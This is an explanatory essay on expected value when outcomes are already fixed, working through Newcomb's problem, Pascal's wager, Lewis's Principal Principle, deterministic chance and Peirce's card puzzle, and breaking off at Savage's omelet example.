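# Expected value when the outcome is already fixed: chance, ignorance, Newcomb's problem and Pascal's wager

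## Two puzzles and a proposed limit on expected value

The expected value of an option with an uncertain result is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In decision theory, the study of how a rational person would choose, the standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected value. When the payoffs measure how much the chooser values each result, and not just the money, expected value is called "expected utility".

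In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Hájek and Jackson imagine a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and costs $1 if it lands tails. If the coin is fair, each side has a probability of 0.5, so accepting has an expected value of (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Someone who cares only about the money, and values every dollar equally, should accept. The $4.50 is the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and no single flip pays that amount.

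Suppose an option pays x₁ in one possible state of the world, x₂ in another, and so on up to xₙ, and that these states have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The option's expected value is then p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ. This formula assumes that the states are independent of the option chosen. Much of the dispute over the first puzzle below is about what "independent" should mean here.

The formula does not include time. The bet has an expected value of 4.5 while the coin is in the air, and the same value after it has landed under somebody's hand, provided nobody has looked. The second use can seem odd, because the coin already shows heads or tails and it is unclear what could still have a one-half chance. This matters little with $10 at stake, but much more depends on it in two famous problems.

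### Newcomb's problem and Pascal's wager

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first problem in 1960, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's own short restatement in his *Scientific American* column. A person faces two boxes and may take either the closed box alone or both. One box, transparent in most later versions, holds $1,000. The closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor with a superb record (Nozick suggests a graduate student from another planet, who has measured the person's brain) has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was that the person would take that box alone. Those who take only the closed box almost always leave with a million, which seems a good reason to do the same. But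 the contents are already fixed, so taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, philosophers have argued about the answer for over fifty years and still disagree.

The second problem is three centuries older and comes from the unfinished notes of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, published as the *Pensées*. In the 1910 English translation, *Thoughts*, Pascal writes that reason cannot decide whether God exists, yet everyone has to bet one way or the other. Someone who bets on God, by believing or at least taking steps towards belief, gains an infinite reward if God exists and gives up something finite if God does not. Someone who bets against God can gain only finite things either way. An infinite reward multiplied by any ordinary probability above zero is still infinite, so betting on God has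 the higher expected value however doubtful God's existence may be. The argument aims to show that believing is the best bet and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* stresses, does not aim to prove that God exists.

Newcomb's problem is about money and Pascal's wager is about salvation, but both involve a settled outcome, meaning one already fixed when the person chooses. The million is either in the closed box or not, and God either exists or does not. One of Gardner's readers, a physicist, suggested that the closed box might instead be like an electron in a quantum experiment, with no definite contents until somebody opens it. Nozick replied with a variation in which the far side of the box is transparent and an onlooker, who has been staring into it for a week, faces no uncertainty about what it contains. This does not seem to change the chooser's problem, and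 it makes it hard to maintain that the contents are still undecided.

Yet the case for taking only the closed box depends on multiplying the million by a probability, such as 0.95, as one would multiply the $10 bet on a coin in mid-air. Pascal also used a coin, writing that a game is under way at the far end of an infinite distance, where "heads or tails will turn up". The future tense is odd, because whether God exists was settled before anyone could bet on it. Pascal did not distinguish chance, a probability that belongs to a process in the world, from credence, a person's degree of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument clearly needs only credence.

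### The chance restriction and four ways to read it

One response to both puzzles is that weighing payoffs by their probabilities makes sense for a die about to be rolled, but not for the contents of a closed box or the existence of God, because no chance process will settle them. This view generalizes to the chance restriction, under which a payoff counts in a decision only if a genuine chance process links it to the choice.

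The proposal has no standard author and no canonical text, and as it stands it is ambiguous. Someone who complains that a bet involves no genuine chance may mean that the outcome is no longer open. Or the complaint may be that chance had no hand in the outcome at any time, or that the choice does nothing to bring the payoff about, or simply that nobody has grounds for the probability in the calculation. These complaints lead to four different rules:

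1. Ignore payoffs that hang on settled facts.
2. Ignore payoffs that hang on facts no chance process ever produced.
3. Ignore differences in payoff that the choice cannot influence.
4. Ignore payoffs whose probability has no basis in evidence.

Rule (1) depends on when the outcome is fixed. Suppose a ticket for next Saturday's lottery and a scratch card have the same price, odds and prizes. The lottery company hasn't drawn the numbers yet, but the printer fixed the scratch card's prize weeks ago, and the coating only hides it. A buyer who followed rule (1) could pay for the lottery ticket but would have to treat the scratch card as worthless.

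Rule (2) concerns how the outcome came about, so scratch cards can pass it if the printer distributed the winning cards at random. A bet between friends on whether 8,051 is a prime number, one that no smaller number except 1 divides exactly, fails it. If neither friend knows the answer, a bet at suitable odds might look attractive to both, but nothing ever happened to make 8,051 prime or not prime. (It is 83 times 97.) Newcomb thought of a similar version of his problem, which Nozick discusses in Gardner's column. The predictor writes down a whole number and leaves it in the closed box, and the chooser gets the million only if the number is prime. The payoff then depends on two settled facts. One is which number the predictor wrote, a past event that could in principle have gone otherwise. The other is whether that number is prime, which is a matter of arithmetic and not the result of any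 event.

Many philosophers of religion hold that God either exists necessarily or could not exist, so the claim that God exists may be like a claim of arithmetic. Even so, Hájek and Jackson argue, people with limited minds should probably not be certain either way, just as they should not be certain about Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If that is right, a reasonable person can have an intermediate credence in something that no chance process could have produced.

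Rule (3) is about influence, the power of a choice to affect which outcome occurs. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that people who fly business class are on average richer than people who fly economy. Buying a business-class ticket does not make someone rich, so under rule (3) a traveller ignores that difference in wealth and asks whether the wider seat is worth the fare.

In Nozick's own, stranger example, a man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died of an inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing baseball would be evidence that he lacks the gene, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career affects what he should believe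 about who his father is, but it can't change who his father is.

The word "differences" matters in rule (3). A bettor can influence whether a covered coin pays him, even though he can't influence how it lies. If it shows heads, he gets $10 by accepting the bet and nothing by refusing. His choice makes that difference, so rule (3) lets it count. The choice facing the man with the unknown father makes no such difference, because whichever man fathered him, his risk of the disease is the same on the baseball field as in the library.

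Applying rule (3) sometimes requires settling a question about causes first. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, take an example from John Calvin, who held that the devout go to heaven. If they go because they are devout, heaven is a reason to be devout. But if God chose them in advance, and their urge to be devout is a side effect of having been chosen, heaven is no reason to be devout, even though the devout go there just as reliably.

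Rule (4) is about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a magician who is about to toss a coin that might be normal, two-headed, two-tailed or biased to any degree. The audience has no information about which. Assigning heads a probability of one half because the coin has two sides would not reflect any knowledge of its bias. Hájek and Jackson suggest that God's existence may be like the toss of such a coin, in which case it might have no probability to use in the calculation. They also give a milder case, the probability that one's neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Most people have some idea of it but could not defend a figure like 0.6432.

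Payoffs can guide a choice without any probabilities. Suppose a correct bet on the magician's coin wins $1, and a bet on heads earns an extra $1 however the coin falls. If the coin lands heads, betting on heads brings $2 and betting on tails brings nothing. If it lands tails, either bet brings $1. Heads is therefore the better bet, but people would have no reason to prefer it if rule (4) required them to ignore the payoffs altogether. A defender of rule (4) does better to forbid only multiplying payoffs by an invented probability, and to allow comparisons that don't need one.

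### One coin, four verdicts

The four rules are easy to confuse because Pascal's wager looks suspicious under several of them at once. Simple bets show how they differ. In the bet on the fair coin that has landed and lies unseen under a hand, the outcome is settled, so rule (1) excludes the $10. Rule (2) does not, because the toss was a chance process, even though it is over. Rule (3) allows the money to count for the reason already given, and rule (4) allows it because everyone knows the coin is fair. The table compares this bet with four others.

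| Payoff | (1) Settled fact | (2) No chance process | (3) No influence | (4) No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on a fair coin before the toss | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| $10 on a fair coin that has landed unseen | ignore | counts | counts | counts |
| $10 on whether 8,051 is prime | ignore | ignore | counts | counts |
| Saturday's lottery prize, for a ticket-holder choosing what to have for dinner | counts | counts | ignore | counts |
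| $1 on the magician's coin before the toss | counts | depends on the coin | counts | ignore |

The bet on 8,051 passes rule (4) because there is evidence about how likely the number is to be prime. About one in nine whole numbers of that size is prime, and the share is higher among odd numbers. So a probability can rest on good evidence even where chance played no part. The magician's coin gets an unclear verdict under rule (2) because a two-headed coin leaves nothing to chance, and the bettor cannot tell whether this coin has two heads.

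The lottery prize is the reverse of the covered coin. The draw is fully random and still to come, but the choice of dinner will not affect it. A person could therefore accept rule (3) and have no objection to bets on settled facts, or accept rule (1) and still count a future draw in choices that do not affect it.

An objection to one rule may not apply to the other three, so the sections below test each one separately against Newcomb's problem, Pascal's wager and some simpler cases. The covered coin raises a question that comes before these tests, because the probability of heads is still one half for the person deciding whether to bet, even though the coin has already landed.

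## What separates chance from ignorance

The coin under the hand has two probabilities of heads at once, a chance and a credence. Before the toss, the physical setup gave heads a chance of one half. Now that the coin has landed, the chance is 1 if it shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. Someone who hasn't seen the coin can't tell which, so her credence in heads stays at one half. She has made no mistake, because her credence depends on what she knows, while the chance depends on the physical state of the coin.

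Most later work on the subject starts from *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, by the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, a particular event has a chance at a particular time, and that chance does not depend on what anyone believes. An atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, would have a certain chance of decaying within the year even if nobody had ever heard of tritium. Chance also differs from frequency, since a coin with an even chance of heads can easily land heads seven times in ten.

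Lewis shows how chance changes with time by imagining someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tosses a coin at every fork and hopes to reach the centre by noon. When she enters, her chance of success may be 42%. By 11:30 she has strayed into a region from which the centre is harder to reach, and her chance has fallen to 26%. By 11:45, after better luck, it has risen to 78%. She reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on her chance of getting there by noon is 100%, because "what's past is no longer chancy," as Lewis puts it.

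Claims about chance also differ from reports of belief in how they can conflict. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* gives the example of two weather forecasters, one who puts the probability of rain at 0.9 and another who puts it at 0.8. If each were only reporting her own degree of belief, they would no more contradict each other than two people reporting their own heights. They do contradict each other, so they must be talking about something besides their own minds. The paper proposes that the chance of rain is the credence a perfect reasoner would have if she knew everything anyone could know at the time.

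### The Principal Principle

Lewis's rule connecting chance to belief is the Principal Principle. Someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no more direct evidence about whether it occurs, should have a credence equal to that chance. In symbols:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is the outcome, such as a coin landing heads at noon, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x. E is any other evidence that is "admissible" at that time. C stands for the degrees of belief a reasonable person could have before gathering evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". If the chance of heads just before noon is 0.5, the degree of belief in heads, given that fact and any admissible evidence, should also be 0.5.

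Evidence is admissible if it is relevant to an outcome only because it is relevant to the outcome's chance. Lewis describes an unevenly weighted coin that has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, which is good reason to doubt that it is fair. But if someone were still certain that the chance of heads on the next toss was one half, the record would give her no separate reason to expect heads.

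Other evidence gives people information about an outcome that its chance does not. If a fairly reliable witness reports in the afternoon that the noon toss came up heads, credence in heads should be close to 1, although the chance just before noon was one half. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, gives the example of a crystal ball that reliably shows the future. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley counts three days of rain as admissible evidence about rain tomorrow, but not the news that everyone will be carrying an umbrella tomorrow. Lewis calls such evidence "inadmissible", which can mislead, because people should use it. He means only that the known chance should no longer fix their credence.

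People often do not know the chance either. Lewis imagines someone who is 27% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be (0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62. In general, credence in an outcome should be the average of its possible chances, weighted by one's credence in each.

Once a coin has landed and is hidden under a hand, the present chance of heads is either 1 or 0. An onlooker who gives each possibility a credence of one half has a credence in heads of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. She could also have reached this figure from the chance of heads just before the toss.

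Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, sees no need to bring in present chances. On his view a toss is a chance event whenever it happens, and yesterday's toss still has a one-half chance of heads today, even for someone who knows it landed tails. He imagines offering a bet on a coin he tossed yesterday, with the result written on a slip of paper. Someone who believes the coin was fair can reasonably bet either way. Lewis and Hoefer agree about this bet, but they disagree about whether the chance remains after the coin lands. That matters to rule (1), which ignores payoffs that depend on settled facts. If Hoefer is right, nobody can defend the rule by saying that settled outcomes have no chance left.

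### Four boxes worth $5 each

Suppose a shop sells four closed boxes, which buyers may open next week. Each will then contain either $10 or nothing. The contents of the first depend on a fair coin that the shopkeeper will toss tomorrow, and those of the second on a fair coin that she tossed yesterday. The third contains $10 if a particular digit of pi that nobody has calculated is odd. The contents of the fourth depend on a stranger's whim tomorrow. A buyer has a credence of one half that any given box will contain the money, and values every dollar equally.

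| What decides the $10 | Chances the buyer considers possible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's coin | 0.5, for certain | 0.5 × $10 = $5 |
| Yesterday's coin | 1 or 0, with credence ½ in each | (½ × $10) + (½ × $0) = $5 |
| A remote digit of pi | 1 or 0, with credence ½ in each | (½ × $10) + (½ × $0) = $5 |
| A stranger's whim | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with credence ⅓ in each | (⅓ × $2) + (⅓ × $5) + (⅓ × $8) = $5 |

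The totals agree whatever the buyer believes about the chances. Let the possible chances of the $10 be x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let her credences in them be c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Averaging over the possible chances gives c₁x₁($10) + c₂x₂($10) + … + cₙxₙ($10), which is $10 × (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ). The sum in the brackets is her credence that the box will contain the money, so using that credence directly gives the same answer. The formula has no term for where a probability comes from, so anyone who wants the chance restriction has to add it as a separate rule.

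Lewis models credence as spread over possible worlds. The digit of pi is the same in all of them, so a reasoner who fitted his model exactly would have no doubt about it. As in the bet on 8,051, the people with intermediate credence are those who have not done the calculation.

The practical difference between the two coins is that someone may be able to look at yesterday's result, but nobody can find out today how tomorrow's coin will land. Suppose yesterday's box costs $4. Buying it without looking has an expected profit of $1. A buyer who could look first would pay $4 only when the box was full, for an expected profit of ½ × $6 = $3, so looking would be worth up to $2 to her.

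The seller may also have looked inside the box. Hoefer notes that the one unreasonable way to bet on yesterday's toss is to let him choose the side, since he saw how the coin landed. This risk may partly explain why people are suspicious of bets on settled outcomes. It gives a buyer good reason to ask who is offering the bet and what they know, but it doesn't make the box worthless to a buyer who has already taken the answers into account.

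### Laplace and the ordinary coin

The restriction also assumes that the world contains genuine chance processes. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace denied this in the early nineteenth century, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He held that every event follows necessarily from what came before it. An intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every body, and could do the calculations, would know both the past and the future with certainty. Laplace thought the path of a molecule of air was as regular as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference was that people can't work out the molecule's path.

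Laplace therefore describes probability as relative partly to ignorance and partly to knowledge. He imagines three urns, A, B and C. One is full of black balls and the other two are full of white ones. For a person who knows only this, the probability that a ball drawn from C will be black is one third. If she learns that A holds white balls, the probability rises to one half, and if she learns that B does too, it rises to 1. Her knowledge changes but the contents of C do not. All the balls in C were the same colour from the start, so the chance of drawing a black one was either 0 or 1 throughout.

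An ordinary coin toss may be more like urn C than it seems. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes tossing as a deterministic process, in which the same starting conditions would always give the same result. The toss seems random because people cannot control the starting conditions finely enough. The paper tests a physical model by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery, which predicts that a coin wobbles in flight, spends slightly more time with its original side up, and so lands on that side about 51% of the time.

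In the study, 48 people made 350,757 tosses with 44 kinds of coin, recording which side started up and filming nearly all the tosses. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval of 50.6% to 50.9%. It landed heads 50.0% of the time. Individual tossers' same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the bias faded with practice. The tossers knew what the study was testing, so some might have influenced their tosses, although Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely.

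So two people watching the same toss can reasonably have different credences. One who doesn't know which side started up should give heads one half, and one who saw heads facing up should give it about 0.508. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that the second person would gain about $19 on average over 1,000 one-dollar bets. Someone who also knew the tosser's record could do better. According to *FAQBism* (2018), a high-speed camera and a good enough computer could predict almost every toss from the first moments of its flight. If so, people give heads one half mostly because they haven't observed enough about the toss.

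But the count of tosses does not prove this. A process with a genuine chance of 50.8% would produce the same totals, and the claim that tossing is deterministic comes from the physics, which is open to dispute. Lewis thought tossing probably is a genuine chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) traces the randomness to the tosser's body instead. Quantum fluctuations in the fluid around certain molecules affect the timing of the toss, and the paper estimates that this could be enough to produce the 50–50 result. The estimate rests on a simplified model and is offered as a plausibility argument.

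### Chance in a deterministic world

People usually look to quantum physics for chances that are more than ignorance, and Lewis suggests replacing the coin with radioactive decay if anyone doubts that tosses are chancy. *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance* gives the example of GRW, a version of quantum theory named after its inventors' initials. In GRW, the physical state of a system mostly changes deterministically, but at every moment it has a definite chance of suddenly "collapsing" into a narrower state. This chance is part of the basic law, and no further fact would let anyone predict the collapse.

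Other versions of quantum theory have no such law. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and their starting positions and the laws together fix everything they later do. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace (2002) describes measurement in the many-worlds theory as a deterministic branching in which every possible result occurs. He argues that people who accept this theory can still let quantum probabilities guide their choices much as Lewis lets chances guide them. *FAQBism* treats even quantum probabilities as degrees of belief. Physicists have not agreed on which of these accounts is right, so quantum experiments do not yet show that the world contains chances of the kind the restriction needs.

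Lewis held that a deterministic world would contain no chances except 0 and 1, and wrote that reconciling determinism with any others "can't be done". *Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) sets out the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a coin in a deterministic world is going to land heads, but its chance of heads is now one half. The complete history of the world so far, together with the laws of nature, logically implies that it will land heads. Lewis counts both history and laws as admissible evidence, so by the Principal Principle, credence in heads given all this evidence should be one half. But credence in something that the evidence logically implies has to be 1. Schaffer resolves the contradiction by concluding that the chance was 1 all along.

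Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, makes the opposing case with the example of an ice cube in warm water. Classical physics, whose laws are deterministic, allows the ice to grow while the water gets hotter. Nobody ever sees this, and the standard explanation is that nearly all the microscopic arrangements of the water and ice lead to melting, so melting is overwhelmingly probable. Loewer objects that if this probability were only a measure of someone's ignorance, it would be hard to see how it could explain anything, since ice melts whatever people know about it.

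Loewer's solution uses Lewis's own theory of natural law. On that theory, the laws are the general truths in the description of the world that best combines simplicity with information. If a description contains only deterministic laws of motion, adding a single probability distribution over the ways the universe could have begun makes it only slightly more complicated but far more informative about ice, gases and much else. The distribution therefore counts as a law, and the probabilities that follow from it are as objective as the laws.

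Glynn's defence is that chances belong to levels of description. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants, each with one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow and one for green. Mendel's laws of heredity give a chance of 3/16 that the offspring will have round, green peas, while the exact positions of all the particles might fix the chance at 1 or 0. Glynn thinks these chances are compatible, just as an event can have a chance of 42% at 11:00 and 26% at 11:30. He answers Schaffer by denying that the full history and laws are admissible relative to the 3/16, because knowing where every particle is would be like owning the crystal ball.

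Hoefer gives the same answer, and adds that a theory of chance is wrong if it allows physicists to discover that lotteries involve no chance. He considers a heavy smoker's chance of lung cancer equally real. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, finds apparent examples of deterministic chance in casinos and evolutionary theory. Meacham observes that the physics of heat also conflicts with Lewis's claim about the past. It can assign a probability between 0 and 1 to a particular temperature at noon based on readings at 11:00 and 1:00, even though noon has passed by the second reading.

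Loewer and Glynn make a strong case that these probabilities are objective, at least in the sense that people can be wrong about them. Whether to call them chances is partly a question of words. Both sides accept that in a deterministic world the exact state of the coin and its surroundings fixes how it will land, and *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* suggests that opponents would accept many of the same everyday claims about coins if they were reworded.

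### Insurance and medicine without chances

The question of wording matters more to someone who counts a payoff only if chance is involved. Suppose the world is deterministic and Lewis is right about what that implies. Then no chance process ever produced anything, and rule (2), which requires one, excludes every uncertain payoff. Consider a homeowner who can pay $300 to insure against a fire that would cost her $200,000. Her credence in a fire this year is 1 in 500, so the policy has an expected payout of $400. But the present state of the wiring, the weather and everything else already fixes whether the house will burn. Under rule (2), she must ignore the payout and count only the $300 cost. Likewise, a patient must ignore the benefit of a drug that cures 60% of people with her illness, because the state of her body and surroundings already fixes whether it will cure her. Rule (2) excludes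 the payoff of Pascal's wager, but it also excludes the benefits of nearly every other precaution people take.

Rule (1) has the same consequences if "settled" includes whatever present facts determine. Its defender can avoid them by calling an outcome settled only once it has happened, so that next month's fire is still unsettled. The rule then depends on when an outcome happens rather than on chance, and it still interferes with medicine. A doctor considering antibiotics before the lab results arrive is betting on a settled fact, because the patient either already has a bacterial infection or doesn't.

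A defender of the restriction could instead accept the chances that Loewer and Glynn describe. House fires and recoveries would then have chances even in a deterministic world, but remote digits of pi would not, and presumably neither would the existence of God. Insurance could then still be justified under rule (2). But the restriction was attractive because a die about to be rolled seemed open in a way that the contents of a closed box are not, and in a deterministic world the die is no more open than the box. The defender therefore needs another reason to count a payoff when its probability comes from a law about dice but not when it comes from good evidence about a box. Bradley's principle that choices should follow the chances does not provide one, because it applies only when people know the chances.

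The homeowner does not know whether the world is deterministic. Rules (1) and (2) do not let her weigh payoffs by her credence about this, because whether the laws of nature are deterministic is a settled fact that no chance process produced. She therefore cannot reduce the value of the policy in proportion to her credence that there are no chances. She would have to find out which version of quantum theory is true before she could decide whether to insure her house.

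## Whether expected value needs a chance process

Defenders of the chance restriction can appeal to repetition to justify treating dice differently from closed boxes. Over many rolls of a die, the average result comes close to the expected value. A closed box has only one set of contents, and God either exists or doesn't, so neither case has a long run. If expected value is a forecast of long-run results, it is not obvious why it should guide decisions in these cases.

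### The long-run argument

The shop's $10 box that depends on tomorrow's coin has an expected profit of $1 at a price of $4, although its buyer ends up either $6 richer or $4 poorer. Suppose she buys 100 of these boxes, each with its own toss. She breaks even if 40 are full, and she has less than a 2% chance of losing money. With 10,000 boxes, a loss is almost impossible, and her average profit will almost certainly be between $0.85 and $1.15 a box. By the law of large numbers, the average result over enough independent trials is very likely to be very close to the expected value.

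Now suppose she buys 100 tickets that each pay $10 if one particular uncalculated digit of pi is odd. Either all of them pay or none does, so at $4 each she gains $600 or loses $400. Buying more tickets raises the stakes but doesn't bring the average payout per ticket any closer to $5. A bet on God's existence seems to be similar, since nobody can repeat it across many universes and average the results.

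This is the best case for the restriction, but the average settles down only when the tickets are on many separate questions, whether or not the answers already exist. Here it doesn't, because all the tickets depend on the same fact. The same would happen with 100 tickets on a single toss tomorrow, even though the toss is a chance process. But 100 tickets on 100 different digits of pi would very probably average out, since about half of the known digits are odd, and so would 100 bets on coins that all landed yesterday.

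A defender could reply that someone who makes only one bet has no long run, but the same is true of someone who rolls a die only once.

### Peirce's two packs of cards

The American philosopher Charles Peirce saw this difficulty in 1878, in an essay reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923). He imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red card. If he draws red he goes to eternal felicity, if black to everlasting woe, and he will never draw again. Peirce wrote that "it would be folly to deny" that the man should choose the mostly red pack.

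But Peirce's own account of probability gave the man no reason to do so. For Peirce, probability belonged to a kind of inference that people can repeat indefinitely. Someone who keeps inferring "this card is red" from "this card comes from the mostly red pack" will be right about 25 times in 26, and the probability is that proportion. A single inference is just right or wrong. Peirce even warned against speaking of an event as if its causes left it more or less free to happen, with a chance of its own, yet the restriction depends on events having such chances.

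Suppose the man chooses the red pack and draws the black card. He could tell himself that he had acted reasonably, but Peirce thought this would only show that his reason was worthless. If he draws a red card, he can only call it a happy accident. He cannot say that he might have drawn black from the other pack, because on Peirce's view such a statement is about what happens whenever people draw from that pack and does not apply to a single draw.

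Peirce did not think a lifetime of decisions would solve the problem either. A life contains a finite number of risks, so its average result can differ from the expected value, just as the result of one draw can. Gamblers sometimes try to force a profit by staking $1 and doubling the stake after every loss, so that the first win recovers their losses and adds $1. A gambler with $1,023 can cover ten losses in a row, from $1 up to $512. In a fair game, he has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of gaining $1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all $1,023, so the expected value is zero.

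Peirce went on to claim that every gambler and every insurance company would go broke if they carried on long enough, which is too strong. Someone who starts with $100, bets $1 at a time at even odds and wins 51% of the time has only about a 2% chance of ever running out of money. But even this gambler has no guarantee that his average winnings per bet will match the expected value by the time he dies.

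Peirce's solution was that logic requires people's interests to extend beyond themselves to an unlimited community, including every being with whom they could have any intellectual contact, "beyond this geological epoch, beyond all bounds". Someone who cared equally about everyone who might face the two packs would have a long run to consider, because about 25 in 26 of those who chose the red pack would be saved. The man himself need not be this selfless, as long as he recognises that such a person would be reasoning well and copies the choice. Peirce admitted there was no reason to think the community would last forever, but held that the hope that it might was enough.

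Cheng reports in *Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment* that the later American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam took up the puzzle. In *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, Putnam retells it with 25 cards in each pack, and suggests that readers who dislike the idea of immortality think of an easy death and a hard one instead. He finds Peirce's answer incredible because a man facing torture would choose the better pack "first and foremost" to avoid being tortured, not for the good of mankind. Putnam adds that if the long run were the only reason to follow probabilities, people should care less about them as they grow old and have fewer bets left to make.

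Putnam offers no replacement. Saying that the man should expect a red card because red is likely only repeats the advice he was asking about. Putnam concludes that people have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which does not derive from any expectation about the long run. He cannot explain this obligation further, and borrows a phrase from Wittgenstein to say so: "This is where my spade is turned." Putnam allows that someone may later find a deeper explanation.

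This matters for the restriction because even a completely random draw has no long run here, and the man should still choose the red pack. So either people have no reason to follow the chances in one-time decisions, or the reason is something other than repetition.

Suppose we change the puzzle so that an attendant has already shuffled both packs and laid the top card of each face down on a table. The man must pick one of these two cards, and the colour of each is now settled too. He would still be foolish to pick the card from the mostly black pack, but rule (1) ignores payoffs that depend on settled facts, so it would give him no reason to prefer either card.

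### Why a higher chance is better

Bradley gives a reason for following the chances that works for a single choice. Suppose two actions, A and B, can each lead to the same two outcomes, one good and one bad, and the person choosing knows the chances. She should prefer A exactly when

ch(good outcome | A) > ch(good outcome | B)

where "ch" stands for chance and the vertical bar again means "given". In Peirce's puzzle the chance of felicity is 25/26 given one pack and 1/26 given the other, so the man should choose the first. He needs no further draws and no interest in anyone else's fate.

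Bradley bases this principle on two claims. The first is that the chance of an outcome given an action measures how effective the action is at producing it. If the chance of a shark attack is 0.01% given a swim after dark, then deciding to swim after dark gives the swimmer a 0.01% chance of an attack. The second is that, all else being equal, a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one. Putnam could still ask why a higher chance is better for someone who gets only one try. Bradley treats this second claim as a requirement on what people should want, which does not follow from any rule about what they should believe. Justification may therefore still run out in his account, but at a different point.

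With some modest assumptions about rational preference, the principle also covers choices with more than two outcomes. In one of Bradley's examples, an urn holds 1 red ball, 10 black balls and 89 white ones. Two lottery tickets each pay $1,000 if someone draws the red ball. One also pays $10 on a black ball, and the other pays $10 on a white ball. Both tickets have the same chance of winning $1,000, but the ticket that pays on white is better because it has a 90% chance of winning at least $10, compared with 11% for the other.

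This does not yet give us expected value. Suppose the choice is between $4 for certain and a one-half chance of $10. The certain $4 gives a higher chance of getting at least $4, and the gamble gives a higher chance of getting $10, so comparing chances does not decide between them. To conclude that the gamble is worth $5, and so better, one has to multiply each payoff by its chance and add the results. Bradley treats that step as a background assumption that most decision theorists share. So knowing the chances is not enough to justify the expected-value formula, even for a fair coin still in the air.

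Following the chances can also go wrong, as in a case Bradley credits to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Armour raises a soldier's chance of surviving a battle, but an oracle who is never wrong tells him that he will either survive without armour or die wearing it. It seems that he should leave the armour behind. Bradley responds that chances should guide people only when they are at least as well informed as the people are, and that if oracles existed, the chances would have to reflect what the oracles know. On this account, people should follow chances because chances contain so much relevant information. This does little to support the restriction, since good evidence about a settled fact is relevant information too.

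Once a coin has landed out of sight, the bettor can't use the principle, because she no longer knows the chances. Bradley's general theory handles such cases by averaging over the possible chances, weighted by her credences, as the buyer of the four boxes did. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether those credences should take account of which action she chooses, but both use credences and consider the payoff.

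Bradley discusses Nozick's story of the man with the unknown father and uses the fact that the outcome is already settled, but only to explain why the man's choice of career doesn't change his chance of a long life. This supports rule (3), the rule about influence, but doesn't support ignoring a bet that pays if the man turns out to be healthy.

### Savage's derivation from preferences

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences instead of chances. *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, opens by criticizing theories that apply probability only to repeatable processes. On such theories, he says, the probability of a particular proposition is either meaningless, or 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Nobody can then use probability to measure how far to trust the proposition or to work out which of several actions is most promising.

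Savage's examples of uncertainty mix past, present and future. A person might be unsure whether a particular egg is rotten, what the temperature was in Chicago at noon yesterday, or how a long series of coin tosses will turn out. His theory makes no formal reference to time, so Lincoln's assassination in 1865 and the return of Halley's comet in 1985, which was still in the future when he wrote, count as the same kind of event.

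Savage's best-known example is an omelet. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The results below are Savage's, but the values the cook places on them are added here for illustration. The letter p is the cook's credence that the sixth egg is rotten.

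| Action | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (6) | no omelet (0) | 6 − 6p |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (5.8) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (4.8) | 5.8 − p |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (5) | five-egg omelet (5) | 5 |

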